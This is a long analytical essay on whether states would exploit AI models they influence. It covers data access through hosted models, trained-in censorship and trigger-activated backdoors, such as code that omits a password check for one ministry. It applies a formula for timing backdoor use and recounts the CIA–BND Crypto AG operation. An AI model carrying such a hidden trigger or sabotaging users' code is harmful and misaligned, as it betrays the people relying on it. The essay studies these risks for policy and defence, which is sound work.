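# Whether governments would use AI models for state ends: ownership, law and strategic interest

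## How a government can act through an AI model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, including working code. A fairly small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the models that much of the world uses. Users therefore often rely on a company that answers to a foreign government, whether they are a bank summarising loan files, a ministry building a chatbot for its citizens, or a programmer who lets a model write half her code. This section considers what that government could do with the model.

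A *government-linked developer* is an AI developer that a state owns in part or whole, funds, or can direct through law or pressure. This definition is broad and can include American firms as well as Chinese ones. *State ends* are a government's purposes, such as espionage, sabotage, censorship or coercion, rather than those of the people who use the model. *Restraint* means that a state does not use a power that it has, or could get, over a model, for whatever reason. It may hold back out of principle or because it is saving the power for a time when it would be more useful.

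### From training to delivery

Developers build a model in stages, and someone with power over the developer can intervene at each one. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model while software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or *weights*, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Whoever picks the text decides which newspapers, histories and code samples shape the weights. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers and rewards for replies that human raters or other programs prefer. Most of a model's tone and refusals come from this stage.

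The developer may then add software around the finished model, such as standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and filters that block certain questions or replies. These are separate from the weights, so an engineer can change them in minutes. Copying the weights also copies whatever the developer trained into them, but not the instructions or filters.

A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers. The user sends text over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API, which lets one program send requests to another), and the provider can see how the model is used, change it or switch it off. *Open weights* are a model's trained parameters, published for download so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese developers, points out that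 these users can also modify the model and keep control of their own data. But they do not get a record of how the developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data.

Many developers both publish a model's weights and sell access to it on their own servers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. An unrelated company can also download the weights and host the model for paying customers. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the annual review of a marketplace that routes requests to models from dozens of labs, describes several providers often competing to serve the same model. A request to a Chinese model may therefore be processed on an American server, where the host can read it but the Chinese developer cannot. Which government has power over a model thus depends on who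 hosts it as well as who made it.

### Five things a state could want

**Reading users' data.** A government can read users' data through a model only if the model is hosted. Fedasiuk (2026) explains in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that a single API request carries the user's question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words at a time for DeepSeek's V3 model. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on that service sends pieces of its own code with every request. Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that such users are in effect filling a database open to the Chinese government, but he infers this from Chinese law and documents no instance of collection.

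A bank that runs downloaded weights on its own machines sends the developer nothing, since a file of numbers cannot open a network connection. The exception is an agent, a model that other software lets browse the web, send email or otherwise act by itself. Somebody could in principle have planted a fault in such a model by training it to send data out, but that would be a much more roundabout way of spying than reading a server's logs.

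**Shaping answers.** A government may want a model to avoid some subjects and give the government's account of others. *Content controls* are the training or filters that decide which political subjects a model discusses and how. Filters work only on a hosted model, but answers trained into a model remain when someone downloads it. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including some that developers had built on Chinese models. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency provided funding. None of the models was entirely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls information guidance, which includes carefully selecting what people read as well as blocking it. Guided answers persisted even in versions that volunteers had altered to remove refusals. The study is qualitative, so it shows that the guidance exists but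 gives little idea of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

**Planting a fault.** A *backdoor* is a hidden weakness or behaviour that someone adds deliberately and that anyone who knows about it can exploit. A *trigger* is a word, user or situation that sets off behaviour the model does not otherwise show. For example, a model might write sound code for everybody but leave out the password check when a request names a certain ministry. Such a fault can be stored in the model's weights and copied with them. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute in which 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

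A provider can target sabotage more easily when it hosts the model. It knows which customer is sending each request, so it can serve that customer an altered model for one afternoon and then restore the original. If the model is instead published as a file, everyone gets the same version. Its maker cannot redirect a backdoor or recall the copies after release, and investigators can study any copy for as long as they need.

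**Withdrawing access.** A provider can close an account or block a whole country from a hosted model, and the customer's service stops that day. A state could also forbid its developers to publish the next version of an open-weight model, but existing copies would keep working. Their users would fall behind over months and have time to look for a replacement. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that Beijing's support for open-weight development is not guaranteed to last.

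**Obtaining uses the developer forbids.** Here the government itself wants to use the model, which is often made in its own country. A *usage restriction* is a developer's contractual or built-in limit on what customers may do with its model, and might rule out weapons or mass surveillance. If the model is hosted and its weights are secret, the developer can notice a forbidden use and refuse it, so the government has to persuade or force the company. If the weights are open, the government needs the company's cooperation much less, because any ministry can download the model and train away its refusals. The licence may also permit this. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were released under licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

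### Ownership, legal compulsion and leverage

Most of these aims require the developer's help, and a government has several ways to get it.

A government can own all or part of the company that makes the model. A majority owner can replace the management. A much smaller stake may be enough if it is a *golden share*, a state shareholding with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. Ownership is the most visible route because shareholdings often appear in company registers, and this visibility attracts political attention. Committees of the US House of Representatives, for example, have examined DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state. But even when a government owns shares, someone still has to give an instruction to alter the model, and an engineer has to carry it out.

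Under *legal compulsion*, a firm must by law obey a government's demand, whoever owns the firm. Fedasiuk's argument about data relies on this kind of duty. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 provides that companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and he reads this duty as applying to private start-ups and state enterprises alike. If he is right, a company would still have the duty even if the government sold all its shares in it.

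*Leverage* is pressure on a firm through contracts, licences, investment or threats, without ownership or a specific legal duty. A government that buys a great deal from a developer can threaten to stop buying, and one that controls permits for exports or data centres can delay them. Leverage is the hardest of these routes to document, because a company may comply after a phone call, which leaves no order for a court to review. A government can also combine routes, for example by holding a golden share in a company while issuing the licences it needs.

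### Design, side effect or defect

Suppose a user tells a Chinese coding model that she works for a Tibetan exile charity, and the program it writes for her has many security flaws. Someone may have deliberately built this behaviour into the model to serve the government's purposes. The flaws could also be a side effect of obeying content rules, if the developer trained the model to avoid Tibetan politics and this unintentionally affected its code. Or they may be ordinary defects, since models often make mistakes and the quality of their work can vary with incidental words in a request.

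Researchers usually study this with a *persona test*, which gives a model the same task while changing only the description of the user. They have run such tests on code-writing models. With enough repetitions, a persona test can establish that a difference is real and how large it is, but finding the cause takes further comparisons.

One can test for an ordinary defect by adding irrelevant details to the prompt. If the code gets just as bad when the user works for a Norwegian florists' association, or if American models' code gets just as bad for the Tibetan charity, politics probably has little to do with it. A side effect of content rules should appear on the subjects that censors care about, in models from several developers under the same regulations, and alongside refusals and evasions on those subjects. It should also be weak or missing in a copy of the model from before post-training,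 if that is when the developer applied the rules.

Deliberate sabotage should produce the same exploitable weakness each time, whereas a defect would produce scattered errors. The saboteur's targets should also be ones that interest an intelligence service, such as a water utility, rather than ones that concern a censor, such as an exile's essay. But a competent saboteur would make the weakness look like a common bug, so an innocent-looking pattern does not rule out sabotage. The strongest evidence would come from outside the model, such as a written order, a witness or the doctored training files. Mozilla's count of open releases suggests that outsiders rarely get to see training files.

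Even proof that a backdoor was deliberate would not show who planted it. Developers gather much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish, so a third party could post doctored documents in the hope that a developer collects them. A backdoor in a Chinese model might have been planted by the Chinese state, a criminal or another government.

### How much the world uses Chinese models

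Nobody has a complete count of how widely open models are used, because people can run open weights anywhere without telling anyone. The best partial count comes from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models had 723 million. Chinese models were also the base for 70% of the new derivatives (adapted versions) that appeared in February 2026. The number of Qwen derivatives has since passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Hugging Face's autumn figures.

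Downloads are a crude measure of use. Automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly inflate the count, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to ten thousand employees counts as one. Lambert and Brand also group downloads by the location of the developer's headquarters, so their totals include downloads made inside China.

By July 2026, American companies on OpenRouter were sending about 58% of their tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models handle text) to Chinese models, up from under 10% in early 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI*, published the same month, cites lower figures from the American broadcaster CNBC, with the share above 30% in every week since early February and peaking at 46%. The two reports may cover different weeks or customers, but both show a steep rise.

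Among all OpenRouter customers, six of the nine busiest models in the week that ended on 22 November 2026 were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th*. Those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and the other three, all American, handled 19 trillion. These numbers shouldn't be read as shares of the world market, because OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can switch models easily, and its data leave out everything that companies buy directly from developers or run on their own machines.

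Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports the firm's estimates that Chinese models took 89% of what American companies spent on open models, but that open models accounted for only 4% of their spending on all models, which would put the Chinese share of the total below 4%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are hosted, took 69% of what companies spent on deploying AI. A government that interferes with a model puts such sales at risk. *Exposure cost* is the lost sales, lost trust and retaliation that a state and its firms face if someone discovers a hidden use.

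The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, the default for all its engineers and uses them for routine jobs such as code review, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Fedasiuk notes that Singapore's national AI programme chose the Chinese model Qwen as its foundation.

Other people use Chinese models indirectly, through products built on them. The American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to Hugging Face's summer figures, reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Colville and colleagues add that the loose licences on Chinese models do not require a company to disclose which model its product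 runs on, so customers may have no way of knowing.

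## When a state gains by leaving a backdoor unused

The more foreign companies rely on Chinese models, the more Beijing stands to lose if one is found to contain a backdoor. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, explains what the Chinese government gains from open releases and why it still allows them. They put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, bring business to Chinese cloud companies, earn the country some goodwill, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Webster doesn't discuss backdoors, but the discovery of one would put all of these gains at risk. He does consider what would happen if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, and compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid.

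Exposure could also lead other governments to retaliate by banning Chinese software more widely or tampering with products that Chinese users rely on. Chinese organisations run Chinese models too, so a foreign intelligence service that learned the trigger could use it against them. The political scientist Joseph Nye calls the general idea *entanglement*. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) summarises it as the claim that states whose systems depend on each other are less likely to launch attacks that would also hurt themselves. A well-chosen trigger weakens this argument, because a phrase such as the name of a foreign ministry will rarely come up by accident in a Chinese bank.

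Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that a supplier gains more from users' continued dependence than from any backdoor. Her precedent is Huawei's network equipment. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of the Chinese state spying through a Huawei backdoor, yet the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks has grown to $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished. She expects similar dependence in AI because users of a free model will need the next release. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), which wants to reduce American use of Chinese models, quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If that is the aim, planting a backdoor would risk the position that Beijing is paying to build.

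American developers also sell abroad, so the US government has similar reasons to leave a backdoor unused. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and shares in Zhipu, a Chinese competitor, then rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Zhipu had just released a strong model, so the order may explain only part of the rise. The order was public, unlike a backdoor, but either would give foreign customers a reason to look for another supplier.

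### What changes in a crisis

The strength of all these reasons can change. In a war over Taiwan, a government might value one day of confusion in an enemy's ports more than several years of software sales. Exposure would also do it less harm, because sanctions would already have ended much of the trade it wanted to protect. A government that had held back only to protect its exports would then have little reason to keep doing so.

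Some reasons to leave a backdoor unused still hold in a crisis, or grow stronger. The target could retaliate with missiles rather than tariffs, and customers in neutral countries would still notice. But a foreign ministry that relies on a Chinese or American model can't assume that whatever restrains that country's government now will still restrain it in a crisis.

### Exploiting a network that others depend on

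Farrell and Newman, who are also political scientists, doubt that mutual dependence is as calming as Nye thinks. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. A state with power over a hub can practise *weaponized interdependence*. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The state can read the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. To do either, it needs both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator comply.

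After the attacks of September 2001, the United States collected huge amounts of internet data passing through American companies. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Yet Washington did not cut other countries off from the internet. Farrell and Newman say this was because it lacked the legal machinery to make internet companies do so, and because several administrations thought that open networks served American interests better. Law and interest both favoured restraint, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

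They also warn that a state can overuse its position. When the United States cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. The more a state exploits a network, the harder others work to avoid it, so even an unscrupulous government has a reason to use it sparingly.

Farrell and Newman wrote before large language models became important, but their conditions readily apply to them. A hosted model is a hub, and a government with power over its host can use both effects. When customers run open weights on their own machines, the developer's government can withhold only the next release. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government has jurisdiction over a hub that distributes Chinese models.

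### Restraint by law and professional norms

A state may also hold back for reasons other than self-interest. Judges can forbid an operation that would benefit the state, officials can refuse to approve it, and engineers can resign or talk to a journalist. On this view, restraint depends more on whether a country has independent courts and professionals who are free to refuse than on the government's calculation of gains.

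Farrell and Newman accept part of this. Privacy laws in the European Union limit the data that internet companies may collect and store, so European governments have less to exploit. Governments can rewrite such laws when they perceive a new threat, but citizens often resist because they fear their government will use the new powers against them.

The American record gives this view some support. The surveillance programme STELLARWIND, which began after the 2001 attacks, alarmed officials in the Bush administration, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel eventually found it illegal. Other programmes soon replaced it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the scale of the surveillance, and legal reforms then partly limited the government's access to Americans' data. Foreigners gained much less protection, mainly through a presidential directive meant to reassure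 allies. European privacy law doesn't stop European governments from spying abroad either. Law therefore restrained these governments mostly in how they treated their own citizens, and it usually gives little protection to someone who uses a model from another country.

### A formula for when to use a secret weapon

If interest does drive the decision, one can ask when using a hidden weakness pays. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), give a simple mathematical answer. They imagine a government with a secret way into a rival's computers. If it uses this now, the rival may notice and close it. If it waits, someone may find and fix the weakness anyway. Their quantities, applied here to a backdoor, are:

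- The *stakes*, s, are what the state would gain by using the backdoor this year. The state knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely each level is.
- The *threshold*, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the state chooses to use the backdoor. G(T) is its average gain in the years when it does.
- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the backdoor still works next year if the state uses it now.
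- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it still works next year if the state leaves it alone.
- The *discount*, w, is the value today of one unit of gain next year. A w of 0.95 means that the state values next year's gains 5% less.

The value of holding the backdoor, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV

The first half covers years in which the stakes reach the threshold. In those years, the state collects its gain and has probability S of keeping the backdoor, which is worth V the next year. The second half covers the other years, in which the state gains nothing that year but has probability P of keeping the backdoor.

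A rule for any single year follows. Using the backdoor yields s + wSV, and leaving it alone yields wPV. The state should therefore use it when s + wSV is larger than wPV, or, after rearranging, when

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value the state expects to lose by acting now. If using the backdoor barely shortens its life, P − S is small and even minor stakes justify using it. If using it would almost certainly expose a backdoor that could otherwise have lasted for years, the state should wait for a major event.

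Axelrod and Iliev give an example in which the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. They set stealth at half of persistence and w at 0.9. When persistence is 10%, the best policy is to use the weapon every year. At 100%, it is to wait until the stakes are 4 or higher. They add that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than ordinary ones, which makes waiting even more attractive.

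### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in 95% of years, using a backdoor would yield a little commercial information and be worth 1. In the other 5%, there is a crisis and using it would be worth 100. Let w be 0.95.

A backdoor with stealth of 0.3 and persistence of 0.9 is worth more if the state saves it for a crisis than if it uses it every year. If the state waits, Pr(s ≥ T) is 0.05 and G(T) is 100, so V is 5 ÷ 0.1735, or about 28.8. If it uses the backdoor every year, its average gain is 5.95 and V is 5.95 ÷ 0.715, or about 8.3. Under the waiting policy, use is justified only when the stakes exceed 0.95 × 0.6 × 28.8, or about 16.4. The stakes are far below that in an ordinary year and far above it in a crisis.

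| Stealth (S) | Persistence (P) | Value of waiting for a crisis | Value of constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 34.5 | 41.0 |

In the second row, an unused backdoor has only a one-in-five chance of lasting the year, so the state has little reason to save it. In the third row, using the backdoor doesn't shorten its life, so the state loses nothing by using it constantly. If stealth stays at 0.3, waiting beats constant use only when persistence is above about 0.43.

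Waiting is risky even in the first row, where the backdoor has only about a 34% chance of surviving until a crisis. It is still the better policy because using the backdoor in a crisis is worth so much more than using it in an ordinary year.

### Adding the cost of exposure

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that this formula leaves out what a state loses after discovery. Their example is the alleged American bugging of the German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which damaged relations between the two countries. Without such losses, they argue, the formula may encourage states to use cyberweapons "early and often". Their own version subtracts a loss in every period after discovery. A simpler correction is to charge a single exposure cost, C, whenever use gives the backdoor away, which happens with probability 1 − S. The rule becomes

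s > w(P − S)V + (1 − S)C

If C is 50, each use of the earlier backdoor, with stealth of 0.3 and persistence of 0.9, carries an expected loss of 35 from exposure. Using it in an ordinary year would make no sense, because the stakes must now exceed about 46, but a crisis worth 100 would still justify it. The expected loss exceeds 100, ruling out use in that crisis too, only when C is above about 143. C can fall in a war, however. If it drops from 150 to 75 once trade has collapsed, using the backdoor in the crisis becomes worthwhile again.

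This version counts no loss to the state if someone finds a backdoor it has never used, but such a discovery would also cause a scandal. If idle backdoors stop working only because they are publicly discovered, and each discovery means a loss of 50 for the state, then holding one is worth about −8.6 and the state would do better never to plant it. With these numbers, that is true for any C above about 38. In practice, many backdoors would lapse harmlessly because customers had moved to a newer model. Still, a loss from exposure that is far too small to stop a state from using a backdoor in a crisis may be enough to stop it from planting one.

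### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Paulson and Griffin argue that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, and that in a polarised political climate every situation looks high-stakes. They also note that Axelrod and Iliev draw each year's stakes afresh, whereas in reality tension this year makes tension next year more likely. The timing advice depends heavily on such assumptions. When Paulson and Griffin assume constant or steadily shrinking gains and losses, the best policy is to use a weapon at once or never. When they let the gains vary randomly over time, larger swings favour earlier use.

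Historical cases don't settle the matter. Axelrod and Iliev say that their formula fits Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Its persistence was low, because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed. Its stealth was high, because it escaped detection for 17 months. Both favour early use. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated these values after the attack, when an analyst can choose inputs that make most decisions look rational, and Paulson and Griffin explain the same attack with a different model.

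Both papers also acknowledge that they leave out the other side's choices. Both treat the state as a single decision-maker, which it isn't. An intelligence agency gets the benefit of a successful operation, while exporters bear most of the cost of exposure. If the agency decides alone, it may act as though C were close to zero. A trade ministry with a say would push for giving C more weight.

Law and professional norms fit badly into either version. Axelrod and Iliev mention international norms and suggest that Stuxnet's planners should have counted the harm of breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage. But this treats breaking a norm as one more harm that a large enough gain can outweigh. A court order or an engineer's refusal, however, can leave the state with no backdoor to use, whatever the stakes.

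### Persistence and stealth in AI models

Developers replace their models quickly, which lowers persistence. Rohozinski reports in *Sovereignty by Download* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 briefly led one ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. According to Sharma, Moonshot published the weights of K2.6's successor, Kimi K3, on 27 July. A backdoor in K2.6 would have begun losing targets within about three months.

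Some customers replace their models much more slowly, and because nobody can recall the copies they downloaded, a backdoor in one could last for years. Companies also build adapted models into other products, and the House Committee on Homeland Security warns that these are hard to trace and can take months to replace. A backdoor saved for a crisis is much more likely to still be there in a hospital or water company that installed a product in 2026 and forgot which model it contained than in a start-up that switches models every quarter. The hospital or water company may also be a more tempting target.

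A government that can direct a developer can also have a new backdoor added to each release. The turnover of models then matters less, because the government keeps its power over the developer. But each release gives another engineer the chance to refuse or to reveal the backdoor, and gives outside researchers another model file to examine.

Persistence also depends on how well others can search for flaws. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that independent researchers had rediscovered only 3–5% of the known weaknesses in two web browsers over three years. AI has made that figure a poor guide. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. States should therefore expect secret flaws in ordinary software to remain usable for less time, and the formula implies that they should use them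 sooner. But a trigger hidden in a model's weights is harder to look for than a mistake in readable code. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors.

Stealth depends mostly on what the state does with the model. Reading the logs of a hosted service leaves nothing for the customer to find, so stealth and persistence are both high, and constant use is the best policy under the formula, as in the bottom row of the table. Sabotage leaves damage that investigators can examine. If they trace it to an open model and work out the trigger, everyone with a copy can check for the backdoor. The formula suggests that a self-interested state would collect data all the time and save sabotage for a crisis, much as the United States read internet traffic for years without cutting off anyone's access.

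Cutting off access is the least secret option, since customers notice at once. Axelrod and Iliev discuss a similar case from 2010, when Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain and China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. At the time, China supplied 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries began to invest in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China wasted its leverage on a minor dispute when it could have lasted for years.

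Later events make that look less certain. In April and October 2025 China extended its export controls on rare earths, even to foreign-made products containing trace amounts of Chinese material, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. Fifteen years after the first cut-off, enough countries still depended on China for the threat to be worth making. Users of AI models might be just as slow to leave a supplier that had shown it would cut them off. In that case a state would lose less by cutting users off than Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning implies, and could do so more often.

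### Why quiet years reveal little

A government that has planted a backdoor and is saving it for a crisis does nothing in an ordinary year, just like a government that has never planted one. An observer therefore can't tell them apart, even after ten ordinary years. With the chances in the example, ten years in a row without a crisis would happen about 60% of the time. Axelrod and Iliev similarly conclude that defenders shouldn't judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low.

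Nobody has documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. This is good evidence against frequent, poorly hidden sabotage, because a backdoor with stealth of 0.3 would go undetected through three years of constant use less than 3% of the time. It is only weak evidence about sabotage that is rarer or better hidden. A backdoor with stealth of 0.9 would go undetected through ten years of constant use about 35% of the time, so even a decade without a scandal wouldn't rule out constant use.

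Evidence that a state is collecting access doesn't show how the state plans to use it either. In August 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warned that hackers working for the Chinese state were seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. Such access is useful for both sabotage and spying, and the agencies described the campaign as espionage.

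To tell whether a government is leaving a backdoor unused on principle or saving it for later, an observer would need to know what the government did in a crisis when it had a usable backdoor and good reason to use it. The records that could show this are usually secret and may stay secret for decades, as they did with the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

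## State backdoors in encryption products: Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries for use by their diplomats, soldiers and spies. Very few knew that from 1970 the company belonged to two intelligence services, the CIA and West Germany's BND, which sold weakened machines and read the messages.

*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) told most of this story for the first time. Miller had read a 96-page history that the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008, though his source allowed The Washington Post to publish only excerpts. Both services were describing their own success, so their claims about its value need some caution. But the documents are almost certainly genuine. American and German officials didn't dispute them, and *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020),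 a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt the CIA history, apart from some errors about Switzerland.

### Influence before ownership

The United States influenced Crypto AG long before the CIA owned it. The founder, Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune supplying cipher machines to the American army in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he developed a new machine that briefly defeated American codebreakers. US officials had plenty of leverage over him because he felt loyal to their country, hoped to keep it as a customer and knew that they could flood the market with surplus wartime machines. In 1951, over dinner with his friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, he agreed to sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved. The United States promised him up to $700,000 for lost sales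 and paid him another $855,000 under a formal agreement in 1960.

At first the arrangement only kept good machines away from certain buyers. Friedman opposed asking Hagelin to doctor the machines because he thought it went too far. But in the mid-1960s electronic circuits began to replace gears, and Hagelin needed outside help. In 1967 the company launched the H-460, a machine whose inner workings were designed entirely by the NSA.

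The CIA and the BND bought the company three years later for about $5.75 million and split the cost equally. Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA worried about what would happen if he sold the company or died. The Americans already had access through leverage, but ownership meant they no longer depended on Hagelin's cooperation. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the buyers behind shell companies and shares that didn't name their owners. When Swiss police tried to identify the owners in 1994, they could trace ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with some German capital.

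### Weak machines that looked strong

A cipher machine of this kind produces a long stream of characters and mixes it with the message. The recipient's machine produces the same stream and removes it. The message is safe as long as nobody else can predict the stream. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a well-designed circuit could produce a stream that looked random and endless but repeated itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes read them in seconds instead of months.

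Crypto AG made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else. In 1979 the CIA and the BND recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, to bring rigged designs to the company's engineers. The agencies required that any weakness escape the usual statistical tests and, if found, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". This is documentary evidence that states have deliberately made backdoors look like ordinary defects.

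The disguise worked even after Argentina became convinced in 1982 that its machines had given away secrets to the British during the Falklands War. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told officials that the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler, but that their main Crypto AG machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

### What the agencies read

Miller counts at least 62 named customers in the documents, including Iran, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and several members of NATO. At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought any of the machines, because they suspected the company's ties to the West.

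During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the NSA read the messages the Egyptian president sent home. A year later it followed Iran's reactions to negotiations over the American hostages in Tehran. During the Iran–Iraq war, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent with Crypto AG machines. According to the CIA history, 80–90% of Iran's communications were readable.

Nothing in Miller's account suggests that the agencies ever used the machines to corrupt or block a customer's messages. They listened all the time, as the timing formula predicts for a backdoor with high stealth and persistence.

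The need to keep the Crypto AG backdoor secret may have limited what the CIA and BND did with the intelligence. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) asks what American officials knew about atrocities in South America, where military governments that used Crypto AG machines were killing their opponents. Exposing these crimes could have revealed how American officials knew about them. Miller notes that the CIA and BND histories largely avoid the subject.

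### What the employees knew

Most of Crypto AG's staff, who numbered more than 250 by the mid-1970s, didn't know who owned the company. Many travelled the world selling or repairing its machines without realising they were rigged.

The Crypto AG engineers closest to the designs often suspected that something was wrong. One of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and in 1977 the chief executive fired him after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, found that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original message. She later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it couldn't break.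 The company built fifty machines with it before executives noticed, and sold those to banks rather than governments.

The chief executive eventually told some of the researchers that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was restricting the company, and most stopped asking. In 1994 the Swiss police questioned 21 people connected with the company, including directors and advisers. According to GPDel, only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours.

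The Crypto AG case suggests that engineers can't be relied on to prevent such operations. Frutiger and Caflisch made some machines secure, but the secret designs came from outside the company, and a few managers who knew about the operation could undo the engineers' work.

### Why Germany left and the CIA stayed

The two owners argued for years about whom to spy on. The Americans wanted to sell rigged machines to almost anyone they could deceive into buying them, including Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all NATO allies at some point during the operation. German officials were uneasy about this, and Wolbert Smidt, a former director at the BND, complained that the United States wanted to treat allies like Third World countries. These objections affected arguments over who received secure machines but didn't stop the partners from spying on allies.

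The risk of exposure was more persuasive. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who didn't know the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months. The BND secretly provided the $1 million Iran demanded for his release, while the CIA refused to contribute because of American policy on ransoms. Bühler came home suspicious and talked to journalists. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's investigation. Iran started buying again almost immediately.

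German leaders feared that further revelations would cause outrage across Europe, and with the Cold War over, they had less reason to take that risk. In September 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17 million. German intelligence officers regretted the sale and blamed the politicians.

Germany and the United States both knew what the operation produced and how close it had come to exposure, yet Germany left and the United States bought its share. Fear of exposure can therefore lead one government to leave an operation that another is willing to continue. Germany's restraint was also limited, since it gave up its share but kept the operation secret.

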